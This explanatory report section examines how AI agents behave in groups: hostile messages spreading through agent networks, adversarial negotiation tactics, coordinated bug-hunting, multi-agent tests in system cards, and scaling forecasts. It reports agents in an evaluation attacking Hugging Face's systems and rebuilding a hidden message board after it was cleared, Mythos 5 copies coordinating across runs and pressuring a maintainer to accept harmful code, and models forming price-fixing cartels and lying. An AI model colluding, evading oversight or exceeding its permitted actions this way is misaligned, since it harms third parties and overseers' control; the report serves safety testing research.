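Six months later, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, noted the near-immunity of Sonnet 4.5 but reported that "even frontier models like GPT-5 struggled" in network environments. It says that a malicious message on the company's internal platform passed through more than 100 agents, but the earlier Microsoft Research post about the experiment gives six agents and more than 100 model calls. The post's figure is more reliable, and the paper may have confused the size of the platform with the size of the test group.

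The two findings are compatible, partly because they involve different models. Sonnet 4.5 did best in the market, while the platform's agents used OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, which had done badly in the market.

The agents also had different opportunities to cause harm. A deceived assistant in the market could waste its own customer's money, but it had no reason to contact other customers' assistants, so the attack didn't spread. An agent on the platform could forward a message to any other agent. Suppose a model obeys 2% of hostile messages. In a market with 100 customers, two would buy from the wrong restaurant, and the model would seem nearly immune. In a network where each compromised agent sends the message to 60 others, 1.2 of them would obey on average, so the attack could keep growing.

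The platform's agents also shared a history, whereas the market was static. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents didn't have to learn from earlier transactions, and suggest simulating markets that change over time.

An agent that almost always resists five tactics can still be vulnerable to others. Huang, Payne and colleagues used a simpler market with one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. When two GPT-5 agents negotiated 1,000 times without special tactics, neither made a loss. The researchers then used software to generate about 30,000 unusual negotiating tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles and gave them to the buyer. With these tactics in use, the seller made a loss in 0.5% of negotiations when it ran on GPT-5, 0.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% with Qwen3-4B.

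This experiment didn't involve a network, so it shows that a wider range of attacks alone can reveal weaknesses. It didn't include Sonnet 4.5, so we don't know whether that model would have done better.

### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

Testing agents individually can also underestimate what they can do as a group. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the same projects.

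| Approach, using Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 coordinating agents | 266 | 27 million | about 100,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |

The table exaggerates the benefit of coordination. The group used about four times as many tokens and could look anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in each project's core code. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core, the two approaches seemed to need a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

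The group found many more flaws overall but only 12 of the 21 that the independent agents found, so neither total is a good estimate of what the model can find. The agents in the group had built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw without being told to, so nobody could have predicted from the independent agents' results which flaws the group would find.

The choice of model mattered too. A coordinating group running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws. Anthropic gives one total for each group, so it is unclear how much the totals would vary if the researchers repeated the search.

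A company building a threat model can't estimate what a group of agents could do by multiplying one agent's score by the number of agents. The group's total may be higher because agents share discoveries, or lower because they repeat each other's work. The company has to test the agents as a group, ideally with the tools and communication channels they would have in practice.

### What tests of single agents missed

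The Cooperative AI Foundation's August 2026 review of three incidents gives examples of group behaviour that tests of single agents had not revealed.

In one case, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents set up a hidden message board and used methods that other agents had posted there. Some justified continuing on the grounds that their peers were doing the same. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it. An agent evaluated alone would have had no peers to imitate and no shared methods to use.

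In the second incident, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across test runs. During the same testing, Mythos 5 also pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. In the third, the GTG-1002 case, a single agent asked to do the whole job in a test might have refused, but none of the agents that did the work saw all of it.

The review concludes that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups. It acknowledges that testing a single agent might in theory bring out the same bad behaviour, but argues that this could not show how a group would develop or what the group could do.

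The OpenAI case is limited as evidence because the company had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and was using models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much their peers influenced them. Outside investigations were still under way when the review appeared. Three incidents are also too few to show how often groups behave this way, but they are enough reason for testers to check whether agents can find each other and what they do when they succeed.

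### Multi-agent tests in system cards

Developers' safety documents include few tests of groups of agents. The Foundation's review states that the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card was Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing businesses, apart from some basic tests in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. That count is slightly too low, because *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about an earlier Anthropic document, describes a search test in which Opus 4.5 directed other Claude models.

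In the July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic compared single agents with teams on two benchmarks. In the first, agents searched the web for obscure information. A team of ten scored 93.6%, about three percentage points above the best single agent, and was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a large token allowance. A team of five was 5.6 times as fast, so doubling the team saved little time. In the second, agents rebuilt a program without seeing its source code, and a team of five reached a given score 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. The teams used extra tokens to achieve these speeds on both benchmarks.

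Anthropic's way of calculating speed would be useful in other network tests. A team's speed normally depends on how busy the developer's servers are, so Anthropic calculated it from the number of tokens each agent used and the time its tools took. This made the comparison between teams and single agents fairer. The tests used a pre-release version of the model without its usual safety filters, so Anthropic recommends the results for that comparison and not as measures of the released product.

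Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 also has a multi-agent section under capabilities, with the program-rebuilding benchmark. These tests measure how well and how quickly a team of agents works, but not whether it leaks data, passes on hostile instructions or does things that a single agent would refuse to do. Anthropic is the only company named here as publishing multi-agent tests in its system cards, and a buyer who wants to compare developers would need the same tests from all of them.

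Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to a safety test because it can reveal collusion. Andon Labs found that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices when it competed there against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to the Foundation's review, Opus 4.8 stopped lying and forming cartels after Anthropic removed some business-related training. But it formed cartels in four of Andon Labs' 12 runs in other simulations, so good behaviour in one simulated market may not carry over to another.

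### From 100 agents to a million

The experiments with working groups of current models have mostly involved between a handful and about 100 agents, though Anthropic's mathematics team had 1,000. Companies could eventually connect millions. The Agent Smith study simulated a million agents, but they had none of the permissions, jobs or owners that real agents have.

Findings about what is possible should hold for networks of any size. If six agents can pass a malicious message around, six similar agents with the same permissions can do so in a network of a million. Fixed limits on payments should also hold, provided that every payment still goes through one gateway with one combined total.

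The failure rate measured for a single contact may also apply to a larger network, but only if growth leaves each agent's situation unchanged. Suppose a supplier's agent reads five messages a day from other agents, and still reads five when the network grows from 100 agents to a million. Researchers could reasonably use the failure rate from the smaller network, at least until attackers adapt. If the agents instead read a public forum, growth could give each post many more readers, so an attack could spread further at the same failure rate.

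Results for whole groups are the least likely to carry over to larger groups, because adding agents affects them in different directions. When Anthropic increased the number of agents building a game together from 10 to 80, the share of their code changes that made it into the final program fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Newer models did much better. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so mainly by avoiding each other's files, while Sonnet 5 agents shared files and got most of their changes accepted. A forecast based on the trend in the older models would have been wrong for the newer ones.

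In the simulated restaurant market, giving assistants 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led the assistants to contact unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. A bigger market could therefore serve customers worse even if it contained better restaurants. But a better search tool might prevent this, since the problem depends on how many businesses an assistant sees rather than how many exist.

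Some failures don't appear until a network reaches a certain size. Suppose a payment service can answer 1,000 queries a second and each agent sends one query a minute. In tests with 100 and 10,000 agents, the service receives about two and 167 queries a second, and neither test shows a delay. With 100,000 agents it receives 1,667, and the queue grows until nobody gets an answer. Extrapolating from the two smaller tests would predict no delay. If agents respond to delays by querying more often, as they did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the service could fail even sooner.

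Rare agents cause a similar problem. If one agent in 100,000 is dangerous because of an unusual combination of memory and permissions, a network of a million agents would have about ten, but a test with 100 agents would have only a 0.1% chance of including one.

The most convincing evidence would come from tests at increasing sizes, perhaps 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, with many runs at each. Before each increase, the researchers would publish a forecast of the result, with a margin of error. A forecasting method that was right about several increases would deserve some trust for the next one. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts for single models in a similar way. The researchers would also need to vary how the agents connect, since a network of small teams and a public forum could behave very differently at the same size. Finally, they would need to compare a simulation with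 a live platform of equal size, because forecasts from small simulations could match larger simulations perfectly and still be wrong about real networks.

Such a series would take a lot of compute. The 45 agents in the bug search used about 600,000 tokens each, so a million agents working at the same rate would use 600 billion in a single run, more than 170 times as many as one pass through MAMUBench. Researchers could replace most of the agents with scripts or small models, but they would have to show that the replacements affect the rest of the network as full agents would. The market results make that doubtful, since some tactics worked on small models but not on larger ones.

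A real network will probably reach a million agents before anyone has properly simulated one that size. Its operator can still admit agents in stages, forecast measures such as queue length and readers per message before each stage, and stop admitting agents if a forecast is wrong. But the operator can't rerun the growth to check whether the stages that went well did so by luck, and a failure during the test could lose the money that agents handle for real people.
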